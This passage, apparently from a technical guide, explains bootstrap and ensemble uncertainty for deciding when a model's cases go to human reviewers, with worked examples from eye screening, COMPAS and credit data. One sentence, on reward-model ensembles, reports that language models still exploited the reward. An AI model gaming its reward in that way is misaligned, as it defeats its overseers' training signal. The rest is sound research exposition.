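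Jain and Bates's networks were less accurate when trained with Dirichlet weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, single networks averaged 80% with the weights and 83% without. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they averaged 51% with the weights and 55% without. Jain and Bates did not train networks with Efron's counts, so their results don't show how much accuracy the Dirichlet weights preserved compared with those counts.

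### Separating the data from the random seed

If each replicate gets its own seed, the spread mixes two effects. The predictions differ because the data differ, and they would also differ if the data were the same. Jain and Bates split the mutual information accordingly. They train several networks with different seeds on each reweighted dataset and average their predictions, which gives one average per dataset. With H as entropy,

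resampling part = H(overall average) − average of H(dataset average)

seed part = average of H(dataset average) − average of H(single prediction).

The resampling and seed components add up to the total mutual information. Suppose two networks trained on one reweighted dataset estimate the probability of disease from a photograph as 0.2 and 0.4, and two trained on another estimate it as 0.3 and 0.7. The average predictions for the two datasets are 0.3 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.4. The total mutual information is 0.074 nats, of which 0.021 comes from resampling and 0.053 from the seeds.

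Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. For each task, they trained B networks on the full data, then drew B sets of Dirichlet weights and trained B networks with each set. They set B to 10, which gave 110 networks per task, except on ImageNet, where they set it to 4. Two tasks used the two photograph collections, and the others were classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant (ISIC) and sorting news articles into four topics (AG News). For the skin lesions, they trained only a small network on top of fixed pretrained features. For the news articles, they started all networks from the same pretrained language model.

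| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's spread relative to seed part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble's spread with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In every task, the seeds contributed more to the bootstrap spread than resampling did. A deep ensemble's spread was close in size to the seeds' contribution and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order. So a deep ensemble captures the larger part of the bootstrap spread while training every network on all the data. It leaves out the part that reflects limited data, which is what Efron's method was meant to measure.

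The left-out part may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because an average over B seeds still contains 1/B of the seed variance, which counts towards the resampling part. If every network had its own seed, this remainder would add roughly 1/B to the ratio. Subtracting 1/B leaves ratios of about 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.45 for ISIC and 0.32 for AG News.

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture most of an uncertainty estimate that matches the Bayesian one in large samples. But their theorem assumes that training comes very close to the single best fit on each dataset, in which case changing the random seed would make almost no difference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the variation between seeds, which makes up most of the estimate in their experiments.

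The seed part also matters less once a system averages its networks. Sluijterman and colleagues give the variance of an average of M networks trained on the same data as

data variance + seed variance / M.

Averaging reduces only the second term, because all M networks share whatever is unusual about the training set. If we set a single network's seed variance to 1, the corrected AG News ratio puts the data variance at 0.32, about a third as large. Averaging ten networks cuts the seed variance to 0.10, which is about a third of the data variance. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. That is plausible when going from one network to five, but after ten there is little seed variance left to remove.

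The share of variance that comes from the data also depends on how much data there is. In a simulation based on a large protein dataset, Sluijterman and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same outcomes and 50 on newly simulated ones. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, most of the variance came from the data. The same can happen with a rare lesion, which may have few examples even in a large screening dataset.

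The simplest design gives each replicate a new set of weights and a new seed, so the spread includes variation from both the data and the seed. Fixing the seed doesn't reliably isolate the variation from the data, since different data can lead training to a different solution from the same starting point. A developer who wants to separate the two needs several seeds per dataset or, for regression, the late restart.

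### When resampling helps

Researchers disagree about whether resampling adds anything useful to an ensemble of networks. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue that it does. They point out that random seeds alone fail in linear regression, where training has a single best solution, so every member ends up with the same coefficients and the spread is zero however little data there is. They prove that an ensemble can match the exact posterior in this setting if each member trains on outcomes with fresh random noise added and has its own randomly drawn prior.

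For neural networks, a prior function serves as the random prior. Each member's output is the sum of a trained network and its own fixed random network. Training adjusts the first network to compensate for the second on the training examples. Far from those examples, it may not compensate, so the members' outputs can differ.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared ensembles with seeds only, with seeds and prior functions, and with resampling added to both. They scored predictions for single inputs and joint predictions for several inputs at once. A fair coin and a coin about which nothing is known both have a 1 in 2 chance of heads on the next toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the unknown one. Scoring joint predictions therefore rewards an ensemble for getting its epistemic uncertainty right, which scoring single predictions may not.

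On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, resampling gave no advantage over well-tuned prior functions. Dwaracherla and colleagues then changed a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes, so that some classes had much noisier labels than others. On the altered data, prior functions barely helped, but mild resampling improved the joint predictions. Resampling changes which noisy labels each replicate trains on, whereas random seeds and prior functions don't depend on how noisy the labels are. Eye photographs may well resemble the altered data, since doctors agree on the label for some conditions more than for others. The researchers did not test deferral, however.

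The mild resampling in these experiments kept each example with a probability of 90% or 75% and scaled up the weights of the kept examples to compensate. On the original labels, keeping only 50% worked worse than not resampling. At 90%, the weights have a variance of 0.11, compared with about 1 for Efron's counts, so to a first approximation the data part of the spread shrinks by a factor of nine, while the seed part does not shrink. The replicates stay accurate, but their spread is close to that of a plain deep ensemble, which is a drawback for a trigger.

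### How many replicates, and the cost

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default. That can be enough to improve predictions, but it gives a noisy uncertainty score for individual cases. If the predictions of the B replicates are roughly normally distributed, their estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2(B − 1)), which is 35% for 5 replicates, 24% for 10 and 7% for 100.

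Small ensembles can also miss a disagreement altogether. Suppose 20% of all possible replicates would label a photograph diseased. Five replicates would all label it healthy 33% of the time, and twenty would do so about 1% of the time.

The developer should set the threshold with the same number of replicates that the deployed system uses. The variance among B predictions, computed around their own average, is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/B, and the mutual information is too low by about the same factor. The shortfall is 20% with 5 replicates and 1% with 100, so a threshold chosen with 100 replicates would be crossed too rarely with 5.

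Training B replicates takes about B times as much compute as training one, although the runs can take place in parallel. A working trigger doesn't need Jain and Bates's full design, which uses B × B networks to separate the effects of the data from those of the seeds. After training, the system has to store B networks and run each of them on every new case. Bootstrapped deep ensembles reduce the compute needed for training but not the storage or the compute needed for predictions, because each of the M networks also has a retrained copy and every prediction takes 2M passes.

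### Cheaper approximations

Retraining only the last layers takes much less computation than training whole networks. The earlier layers convert each photograph into a list of numbers once, and each replicate fits a small model to those numbers. The ISIC experiment used this method, with 2,048 numbers per image. But the replicates share every mistake in the fixed layers. If those layers discard the detail that reveals a lesion, retraining the final layers cannot recover it.

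Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how the fitted parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let wᵢ be the weight of example i, with an average of 1, and gᵢ the gradient of its loss at the fitted parameters. H now stands for the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The approximate change in the parameters is

−(1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1) H⁻¹ gᵢ.

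This is one step of Newton's method towards the best fit for the new weights. After computing the terms once, a developer can produce a hundred approximate replicates by drawing new weights and adding up the weighted terms.

Jain and Bates tried this with a small network for handwritten digits, changing only its last two layers. They used influence functions to approximate 100 replicates, then compared the mutual information from these with an estimate from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The two estimates were correlated, but those from influence functions were about ten times smaller.

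Jain and Bates suspect that the shortfall arises because the approximation starts from a single trained network, which leaves out the seed part. That probably explains only some of it, since the total spread in their four main tasks was about three to six times the resampling part. The fixed earlier layers may account for some of the rest. Dropout is also a doubtful standard, since Sluijterman and colleagues note that its spread depends on the dropout rate the developer chooses. A constant factor of ten would not affect a trigger with its own threshold, because the order of the cases would stay the same, but a correlation with dropout doesn't show that this order is right.

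Jain and Bates also tested datamodels, which predict a network's output on one test image from the weights of the training images. On CIFAR-10, these estimates ranked images much as dropout did, but were again consistently lower. This approach is unsuitable for a deployed trigger as it stands, because each new image would need its own datamodel. These datamodels also predict the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class, which can't be computed without knowing the correct answer.

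### What can be resampled for a language model

A developer can't repeat pretraining a large language model for each replicate, and usually has no access to the pretraining data. Later training stages use much smaller datasets that the developer may control.

One of these is the data for fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a task. A developer can fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, instead of changing all the model's weights. A common type adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. If the large matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Each replicate can then be an adapter trained on its own resample of the fine-tuning data, and all of them can share one copy of the original model.

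The spread among such adapters measures the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning, given the pretrained model. If the pretrained model gets a fact about a drug wrong and the fine-tuning data don't mention that drug, every adapted model is likely to make the same error. The AG News result has the same limit, since all 110 networks started from the same pretrained weights.

A developer can also resample the data behind a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores a language model's answers. Training on different resamples of these choices gives several reward models, and the developer can send an answer to a person when they strongly disagree about it. Here too, the models can share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles of reward models with different random seeds. Ensembles whose members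 were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. But neither stopped language models from exploiting the reward, because in some cases all members made similar errors. Resampling the choices would not remove an error present in most of them, such as a general preference for longer answers.

Some systems adapt a language model by changing its instructions rather than its parameters. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one to predict which epilepsy drugs doctors in Uganda would prescribe. It goes through the records of 50 patients in 15 rounds, compares its predictions with the actual prescriptions, and revises a written memory of lessons after each round. The researchers kept the five versions of the memory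 that did best on validation patients and averaged the predictions made with each. On the half of cases where the average was most confident, the system reached 95% precision.

The five memories are successive stages of one learning run on the same patients, not bootstrap replicates. Each later memory builds on the earlier ones, so their disagreement partly reflects how the memory developed. To produce each bootstrap replicate, the developer would draw 50 patients with replacement and repeat all 15 rounds from an empty memory.

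### Refitting a calibration curve 100 times

Resampling the labelled set that calibrates the trigger is often the option that takes the least computation. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) describes this for database queries that ask a language model a yes-or-no question about every row, such as whether a customer review is negative. A small model scores each row first. The system accepts rows with high scores, rejects rows with low scores and sends the rest to a much larger model, as a deferral trigger would send them to a person.

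A score of 0.7 from the small model doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance that the answer is yes. The system therefore sends some rows to the large model, treats its answers as correct, and fits a smooth curve that converts scores into probabilities. With few labelled rows, the curve itself is uncertain. The bootstrap version of the method handles this as follows:

1. Fit the main curve to all the labelled rows.
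2. Draw 100 resamples of the labelled rows and fit a curve to each.
3. For a new row, read off the probability that each of the 100 curves gives for its score, and convert these to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Subtract their average, which leaves 100 deviations.
5. Pick a random quantile of the deviations, add it to the log-odds from the main curve, and convert the result back to a probability.
6. Accept or reject the row if this probability is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and otherwise send it to the large model.

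Suppose the main curve gives a row a probability of 0.80, the upper threshold is 0.75, and the deviations, in log-odds, are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.7. Adding the 10th percentile of the deviations lowers the probability to 0.62, and the row goes to the large model. Adding the 90th percentile raises it to 0.91, and the system accepts the row. About a third of such rows go to the large model. If more labels cut the standard deviation by two thirds, about 11% do. The random choice also supplies new labels at scores where the curve is uncertain, which improves the next fit.

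This design trains the main curve on all the data and uses the resamples only to get the deviations, so the 63% problem doesn't affect the main curve. It needs about 100 times as much computation as Liskowski and Schmaus's default version, which calculates the curve's uncertainty from a formula, but refitting a curve with one input takes far less computation than refitting a network. Liskowski and Schmaus recommend the bootstrap when there are very few labels or one answer is rare, but resampling can fail in those same conditions. All the published experiments use the default version, so they don't show whether the bootstrap routes rows better.

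The spread among the 100 curves is the same for every row with the same score. It shows how well the labels determine the conversion at that score, but it can't flag an unusual row that the small model gives an ordinary score. Replicates of the model itself could differ on such a row.

### Why sampling several answers is not a bootstrap

A language model usually picks its words at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it can give different answers when asked the same question twenty times. All twenty answers come from the same parameters and training data, so their disagreement is not a bootstrap spread, although it looks like one and requires no extra training.

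If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, about 18 of 20 sampled answers will be "yes", and more samples will only bring the share closer to 90%. The samples therefore estimate a probability that the model has already computed. Models fine-tuned on other resamples might give "yes" a probability of 0.2, and no number of samples from the first model would reveal this. Conversely, a good model asked to predict the toss of a fair coin should answer "heads" about half the time, so its answers disagree as much as possible even though there is no epistemic uncertainty for more data to reduce.

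The amount of disagreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the sampling more or less random. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "yes" answers to 99%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 75%. At a temperature of zero, all the answers are the same. The training data and the uncertainty they leave are the same at every temperature.

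## Choosing the score and the threshold for deferral

The B replicates give B probabilities for each new case. A deferral trigger has to reduce them to a single score and compare it with a threshold. The choice of score matters because different measures of uncertainty can rank the same two cases in opposite orders.

### Four scores

Let p₁, ..., p_B be the replicates' disease probabilities for one photograph, p̄ their average and H the entropy.

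- **Variance:** (1/B) Σ (p_b − p̄)², the average squared distance between the replicates and their mean.
- **Mutual information:** H(p̄) − (1/B) Σ H(p_b), the score in Jain and Bates's theorem.
- **Disagreement:** 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)), the share of pairs of replicates that give different labels, when B₀ replicates label the eye healthy and B₁ label it diseased.
- **Total predictive entropy:** H(p̄), which ignores how the separate predictions differ and looks only at their average.

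For the photograph to which four replicates gave 0.05, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.85, the average is 0.45, the variance is 0.091 and the mutual information is 0.21 nats. Four of the six pairs disagree about the label, so disagreement is 0.67, and the total entropy is 0.69 nats. For the photograph with 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09, the variance is 0.0001, the mutual information is 0.0007 nats, disagreement is 0 and the total entropy is 0.31 nats. All four scores are higher for the first photograph.

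Variance and mutual information are meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty, while total entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty. With two classes, total entropy ranks cases in the same order as the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄, which is the averaged model's estimate of its chance of error. Disagreement is harder to classify because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each replicate's prediction falls on. Replicates that predict 0.49 and 0.51 disagree, while replicates that predict 0.55 and 0.99 do not.

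### Comparing the model's errors with the person's

None of these scores takes account of the person who will receive the case. A cost rule does. Let e_m(x) be the chance that the model gets case x wrong, e_h(x) the chance that the person does, and c the cost of one review in units of wrong decisions. If c is 0.03, a hundred reviews cost as much as three wrong decisions. Leaving the case to the model costs e_m(x) on average, and deferring it costs e_h(x) + c. The system should therefore defer when

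e_m(x) > e_h(x) + c.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace this line of work to Chow's 1970 study of the trade-off between accuracy and rejection. In the classical version, declining to answer carries a fixed penalty c, so a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. Mozannar and Sontag replace the fixed penalty with the expert's chance of error, optionally plus a charge for the expert's time.

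The rule also works when some mistakes are worse than others, with expected losses in place of error rates. Suppose that missing a diseased eye counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. If the model gives an eye a 3% probability of disease and labels it healthy, the expected loss is 0.03 × 10 = 0.30. A doctor who gets 5% of diseased eyes and 5% of healthy eyes wrong has an expected loss of about 0.06, or 0.09 after adding 0.03 for the review, so this eye should go to the doctor. If both mistakes are equally bad, it should stay with the model, whose 3% chance of error is below the doctor's 5% plus 3% for the review.

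### Two photographs that separate the scores

Suppose the predictions for a borderline photograph average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01, because the training set contained many similar eyes and half of them were diseased. For an unstable photograph, the predictions average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.05, because few training examples resembled it.

| Score | Borderline photograph | Unstable photograph | Deferred first |
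|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | Unstable |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0002 | 0.043 | Unstable |
| Disagreement | About 0.5 | About 0 | Borderline |
| Total predictive entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.13 | Borderline |
| Model's chance of error | 0.50 | 0.03 | Borderline |

The mutual information here comes from the approximation variance/(2p(1 − p)). If the predictions follow a Beta distribution, the exact figure for the unstable photograph is nearer 0.03, which doesn't change the order.

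If the average probabilities are correct, the model errs on half of all cases like the borderline photograph and on 3% of cases like the unstable one. If people err on 5% of cases and each review counts as 0.03 wrong decisions, only the borderline photograph should go to a person. If the person has time for just one of the two, a trigger based on mutual information selects the unstable photograph. The expected loss for the pair is then 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58 wrong decisions, compared with 0.11 for a trigger based on total entropy and about 0.35 for a random choice.

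If the doctor can only guess on the borderline photograph, deferring it has an expected loss of 0.53, slightly more than the model's 0.50, so neither photograph should go to her.

The mutual information correctly reflects the instability of the photograph's prediction, since more data could well move its probability from 0.97 to 0.90 or 0.99. But the label would be "diseased" either way, and a deferral trigger is only useful if the person might decide differently.

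### When epistemic uncertainty is the right score

The right score depends on what the person knows that the model doesn't. Suppose a doctor sees only the photograph, but has seen so many eyes that she knows exactly what share of eyes with this appearance are diseased. When that share is one half, she will be right only half the time. She does better than the model only when the model's estimate is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the true share.

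If the replicates approximate a posterior, we can use them to estimate how much better the doctor would do than the model. Suppose the system labels a photograph healthy, and one replicate gives it a disease probability of 0.85. If that replicate is right, the model errs 85% of the time and the doctor 15%, a gain of 0.70. Replicates below 0.5 add no gain. For the photograph with predictions of 0.05, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.85, the average gain is (0 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.70)/4 = 0.225, well above the 0.03 needed to justify a review. The gain is below 0.01 for the borderline photograph and practically zero for the unstable one, so the model decides both. Decision analysts call this average gain the expected value of perfect information.

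Epistemic uncertainty is a sensible basis for deferral when the person understands how the photograph relates to the disease better than the model does but has no further evidence about the patient. Even then, only uncertainty that could change the label matters. When the person can examine the patient or order a test, she may be about equally accurate on every case, and the model's chance of error is then the better score.

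Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this last point in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). They study small models that pass hard cases to larger ones, but the cost rule is the same. Deferring the least confident cases is optimal if the model's chance of being right and its advantage over the expert rank cases in the same order. This is guaranteed when the expert's error rate is the same for every case.

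A confidence trigger can fail when the expert is a specialist. If a retina specialist is nearly perfect on retinopathy but close to guessing on another condition, the trigger may send her the cases where she does worse than the model. It also fails when labels are noisy. If nobody can predict the recorded label of some photographs, the model will have low confidence in its predictions for them, but sending them to a doctor gains nothing. Jitkrittum and colleagues list distribution shift as another cause of failure.

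Their remedy is to train a second model to predict the gain from deferring. In one version, its target is 1 for cases that only the expert gets right, −1 for cases that only the first model gets right, and 0 for the rest. Mozannar and Sontag instead train the classifier itself with an extra "defer" output, so that it can specialize in cases the expert finds hard. Unlike a bootstrap trigger, both methods need the expert's answers on a set of labelled cases. A hospital may have these answers if it has kept its doctors' original readings.

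### Whether the spread finds errors the average misses

The two-photograph example assumed that the average probabilities were correct. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a set of models epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same collection of predictions, the outcome occurs as often as the average prediction indicates. The paper shows that, for such a set, the spread of the predictions adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. Among cases with an average of 0.97, the prediction would be wrong 3% of the time whether the standard deviation was 0.05 or 0.01.

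An equivalent condition is that the variance matches the average squared distance between the replicates and the observed frequency. If two replicates predict 0.6 and 0.8, their variance is 0.01. If 70% of such cases turn out positive, the average squared distance is also 0.01. If only 50% do, the average squared distance is 0.05, so the variance understates how far the replicates are from the observed frequency.

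Hoarau measured this mismatch for several methods. Random forests, which usually train each tree on a bootstrap resample, did worst among the methods that use the variance of predictions, both on simulated data and on CIFAR-10. On the simulated data, their mismatch fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. So bootstrap spread may well help find errors in practice, but only because the averages are imperfect.

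To check whether the spread of bootstrap predictions helps a trigger find errors, a developer can take held-out cases with similar average predictions, split them into high-spread and low-spread halves, and compare the error rates. If the rates are equal, the spread adds nothing to the average prediction for this purpose.

### One model or the average of all of them

The meaning of disagreement also depends on which prediction the system uses. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, compare deploying one of several plausible models with deploying their average. For the four replicates with widely spread predictions, the total entropy of 0.69 nats splits into 0.21 of disagreement and 0.48 of average entropy. If the hospital will use just one of the four, the 0.21 measures uncertainty about which one to use and counts as epistemic. If the hospital uses the average,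 it has no model left to choose, and the 0.21 is part of the entropy of the deployed prediction, which people usually read as aleatoric. The expected loss is the same in both cases.

If the system averages the replicates' predictions, the total entropy of that average already includes their disagreement, so a trigger that adds mutual information to it counts the disagreement twice. The entropy of a single model trained on all the data doesn't include the disagreement, which applies when the system predicts with that model and uses replicates only to measure the spread.

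The ensemble's average prediction would still change somewhat with a new training set, but usually less than a single model's would. Measuring this remaining instability requires retraining the whole ensemble on each of several resamples.

### Abstaining when bootstrap models disagree

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, ran that kind of experiment as part of a large test of a bootstrap trigger. They study datasets from research on fairness, such as COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If a prediction flips when the training set changes slightly, they argue, the decision about that person is effectively arbitrary. Their procedure is as follows:

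1. Split the data into training and test sets, draw 101 bootstrap resamples of the training set, and train a model on each.
2. For each test case, compute self-consistency, which is the share of pairs of models that agree, or 1 minus the disagreement score above.
3. If self-consistency is at least 0.75, use the majority label. Otherwise abstain.

With 101 models, a threshold of 0.75 allows at most 14 dissenting votes. On COMPAS, random forests split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the test cases.

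Cooper and colleagues repeated the procedure on 10 random splits of most datasets. They report results separately for two groups, split by race for COMPAS and by sex for the other datasets below. Where one row covers both groups, it gives the range.

| Dataset | Model | Abstention rate | Average error of single models | Error among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 22–23% | 33% | 28–29% |
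| COMPAS | Random forest | 54% | 36–37% | 23–24% |
| Old Adult (income), women | Random forest | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Old Adult (income), men | Random forest | 28% | 21% | 11% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | 65% | 32–33% | 10% |
| Taiwan Credit | Decision tree | 57–60% | 27–29% | 10–11% |
| New Adult (income) | Decision tree | 49–51% | 24–26% | 7–8% |
| New Adult (income) | Logistic regression | 1% | 22% | 21–22% |

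Disagreement is clearly a useful sign of error in the less stable models. On Old Adult, single random forests had an average error of 17% overall, 8% on accepted cases and close to 40% on cases where the system abstained. But people would have to decide more than half of the COMPAS cases, and on Old Adult they would review men's cases two and a half times as often as women's.

On New Adult, the 101 logistic regression models agree on 99% of cases, yet they are wrong on more than a fifth of those cases. Resampling hardly changes the fitted model, so the models rarely disagree enough to trigger deferral.

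Part of the improvement comes from the majority vote on accepted cases rather than from abstention. In a second version, Cooper and colleagues replaced each of the 101 models with an ensemble of bootstrap models. On Old Adult, each ensemble had 51 models, for a total of 5,151 random forests per split. The ensembles disagreed far less, and abstention fell from 11% to 2% for women and from 28% to 5% for men. The error among accepted cases was 14%, so voting may account for about three points of the nine-point drop in error from 17% to 8%.

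As with the glaucoma photographs, the overall error rate can hide failures on the rarer class. On Taiwan Credit, where the task is to predict default, single decision trees predict default for 23% of women, but the system does so for only 3% of the women whose cases it accepts. Most borrowers repay, so the replicates agree mainly when they predict repayment. The published prediction and error rates imply that single trees miss 59% of the women who default, while the system misses 79% of the defaulters among the cases it accepts. The total number of missed defaulters still falls, because people now decide 57% of the cases.

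### Spread in the dangerous classes

One response is to score uncertainty about the classes where a miss does most harm. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split the approximate mutual information into a contribution from each class. For class k, with average probability μ_k, the contribution is

C_k = variance of p_k / (2μ_k).

The denominator gives the same variance more weight when the class is rare, as in the two-class approximation. The raw variance lacks this correction and can't exceed μ_k(1 − μ_k), so for a class with μ_k = 0.01 it stays below 0.01 however much the models disagree.

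Toure and Stephens tested this on 39,970 photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, treating the two most severe of four grades as dangerous. They drew 30 predictions per photograph from an approximate Bayesian posterior rather than from bootstrap replicates, and compared ten deferral scores. For each score, they measured the share of severe cases labelled safe among those the network did not defer.

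At 80% coverage, the network missed 30% of these cases when the score was the larger C_k of the two severe grades. It missed 34% with mutual information, 40% with total entropy, and 41% with the summed variance of the severe grades. No screening programme should accept even the lowest of these miss rates. Mutual information did better than total entropy here, although the two-photograph example favoured entropy. That example counted every error equally and assumed correct probabilities, whereas this test counts only dangerous misses.

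The ranking also depended on how Toure and Stephens produced the predictions. With dropout, the larger C_k barely beat mutual information over the whole range of coverage. The best score, both with dropout and with a deep ensemble of five networks, also depends on whether probability moves between a safe grade and a severe one from one prediction to the next. None of these rankings necessarily carries over to bootstrap replicates.

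The comparison also omits the average probability of the severe grades. When the network labels an eye safe, this probability is its estimate of the chance that it has missed severe disease. If that is the most serious mistake, this is the first score to try under the cost rule. A developer should include it in the comparison before concluding that a per-class spread is needed.

### Recalibration and the order of cases

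Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers commonly recalibrate their probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T, fitted on held-out data. With T = 1.35, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.84. Scaling never changes which of two probabilities is larger, so a two-class trigger that defers the least confident 20% defers the same cases before and after recalibration.

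Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, confirms this for a network that marks blood vessels in eye photographs pixel by pixel. Wrongly labelled pixels got a higher uncertainty than correctly labelled ones 72% of the time with dropout and 88% of the time with test-time augmentation, which compares predictions on flipped and rotated copies of the image. Temperature scaling changed neither figure.

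The order stays the same only if the transformation applies to the final score or to the averaged two-class probability. Rescaling each replicate and then recomputing the spread can reverse it. Suppose two replicates give one photograph 0.45 and 0.55, and a second photograph 0.95 and 0.99. The first has the larger standard deviation, 0.05 compared with 0.02. With T = 2, the predictions become 0.475 and 0.525 for the first photograph and 0.81 and 0.91 for the second, which now has the larger standard deviation, 0.048 compared with 0.025.

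Recalibration still matters for the cost rule, which compares the model's estimated chance of error with a fixed threshold such as 8%. If the estimate is 3% when the true chance is 12%, the rule will keep cases that it should defer.

Scores that combine two quantities are more sensitive to such transformations. Maganti multiplies the uncertainty by 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. With dropout, a threshold on this product deferred 11% of pixels and cut the error rate among accepted pixels from 6.6% to 3.4%, whereas a threshold on mutual information alone deferred 33% and cut the rate only to 4.8%. With test-time augmentation, the multiplication made little difference.

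The result supports what the two photographs showed, that a score based only on spread wastes reviews on cases whose label is not in doubt. But the product does not fully solve the problem, because multiplying the variance or the mutual information by this factor still ranks the unstable photograph above the borderline one. Using the standard deviation instead reverses that order, even though the standard deviation and the variance rank cases identically on their own.

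### Reading a threshold off the risk-coverage curve

The developer needs labelled cases that were not used to train the replicates to set the threshold, because models tend to agree too much on their own training data. The developer scores these cases, sorts them by score from lowest to highest, and computes the error rate among the accepted cases at each possible threshold. Plotting this rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

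Suppose a hospital has 2,000 held-out photographs, and the model gets 240 of them wrong. The last column is the number of model errors plus a penalty of 0.08 for each deferred photograph. The penalty is the 5% human error rate plus 3% for the review itself.

| Coverage | Errors among accepted | Error rate among accepted | Error rate in the last 200 deferred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 | 12.0% | – | 240 |
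| 90% | 144 | 8.0% | 48% | 160 |
| 80% | 80 | 5.0% | 32% | 112 |
| 70% | 49 | 3.5% | 15.5% | 97 |
| 60% | 36 | 3.0% | 6.5% | 100 |

The total cost is lowest at 70% coverage. Below that, the model is wrong on only 6.5% of the next 200 photographs, so sending them to a doctor costs more than it saves. The developer should therefore look at the error rate of the cases near the threshold, because the error rate among all accepted cases fell below 8% long before deferral stopped being worthwhile.

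Some hospitals will instead want to promise a maximum error rate among accepted cases, such as 5%. In the table, 80% coverage gives an error rate of 5% (80 errors in 1,600 photographs), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 6%. At 70% coverage, the upper end of the range is about 4.5%, which is safely below the limit. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also makes the result look better than it is, so the hospital should check its chosen threshold on a second held-out set.

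The disagreement score may have no threshold that gives the chosen coverage. Five replicates can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so there are three possible scores, and a threshold must accept or defer all cases with the same score. With 101 replicates there are 51 possible scores, though many cases may still tie at zero.

### Setting the threshold by review capacity

The number of available doctors often determines the threshold. If 400 photographs arrive each day and the doctors can read 60, the trigger can defer 15%, and the threshold is the 85th percentile of the held-out scores. This defers an average of 60 photographs a day, but if photographs arrive independently, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 7 and exceeds 60 on almost half of all days. Deferring 12% keeps the number within 60 on about 97% of days. Alternatively, if patients can wait until the evening, the hospital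 can collect the day's photographs and send the doctors the 60 with the highest scores.

A fixed daily quota can defer correct decisions on easy days and leave some errors unreviewed on hard ones. Maganti describes the same problem for a rule that defers a fixed share of the pixels in every image. A fixed threshold defers more cases on harder days, but it makes the workload unpredictable and can become unsuitable when the deployed data change.

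Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, capping the deferral rate is equivalent to setting some review cost. In the example above, a hospital that can defer only 10% of cases stops deferring at the point where about 40% of the model's decisions are wrong. With a human error rate of 5%, the hospital is acting as if a review costs about a third as much as a wrong decision, more than ten times the 3% it assumed. Reviewing the next 200 photographs would replace 64 model errors with about 10 human ones, a reduction the hospital can weigh against the salary of another doctor.

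## Resampling when training examples are not independent

When training examples are related, the bootstrap spread is usually too small, so a trigger based on it may leave the AI to decide cases that should go to people, even without distribution shift.

### What resampling one example at a time loses

Imagine a long series of measurements in which each one shares part of its noise with the next:

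Xᵢ = eᵢ + 0.5eᵢ₊₁

The e's are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so each measurement has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. X₁ and X₂ both contain e₂, which gives them a covariance of 0.5. Measurements more than one step apart share no noise, so they are independent.

Let γ(s) be the covariance of two measurements s steps apart, so that γ(0) is the variance of a single one. In a large sample, n times the variance of the mean is approximately

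γ(0) + 2γ(1) + 2γ(2) + ... = 1.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.25.

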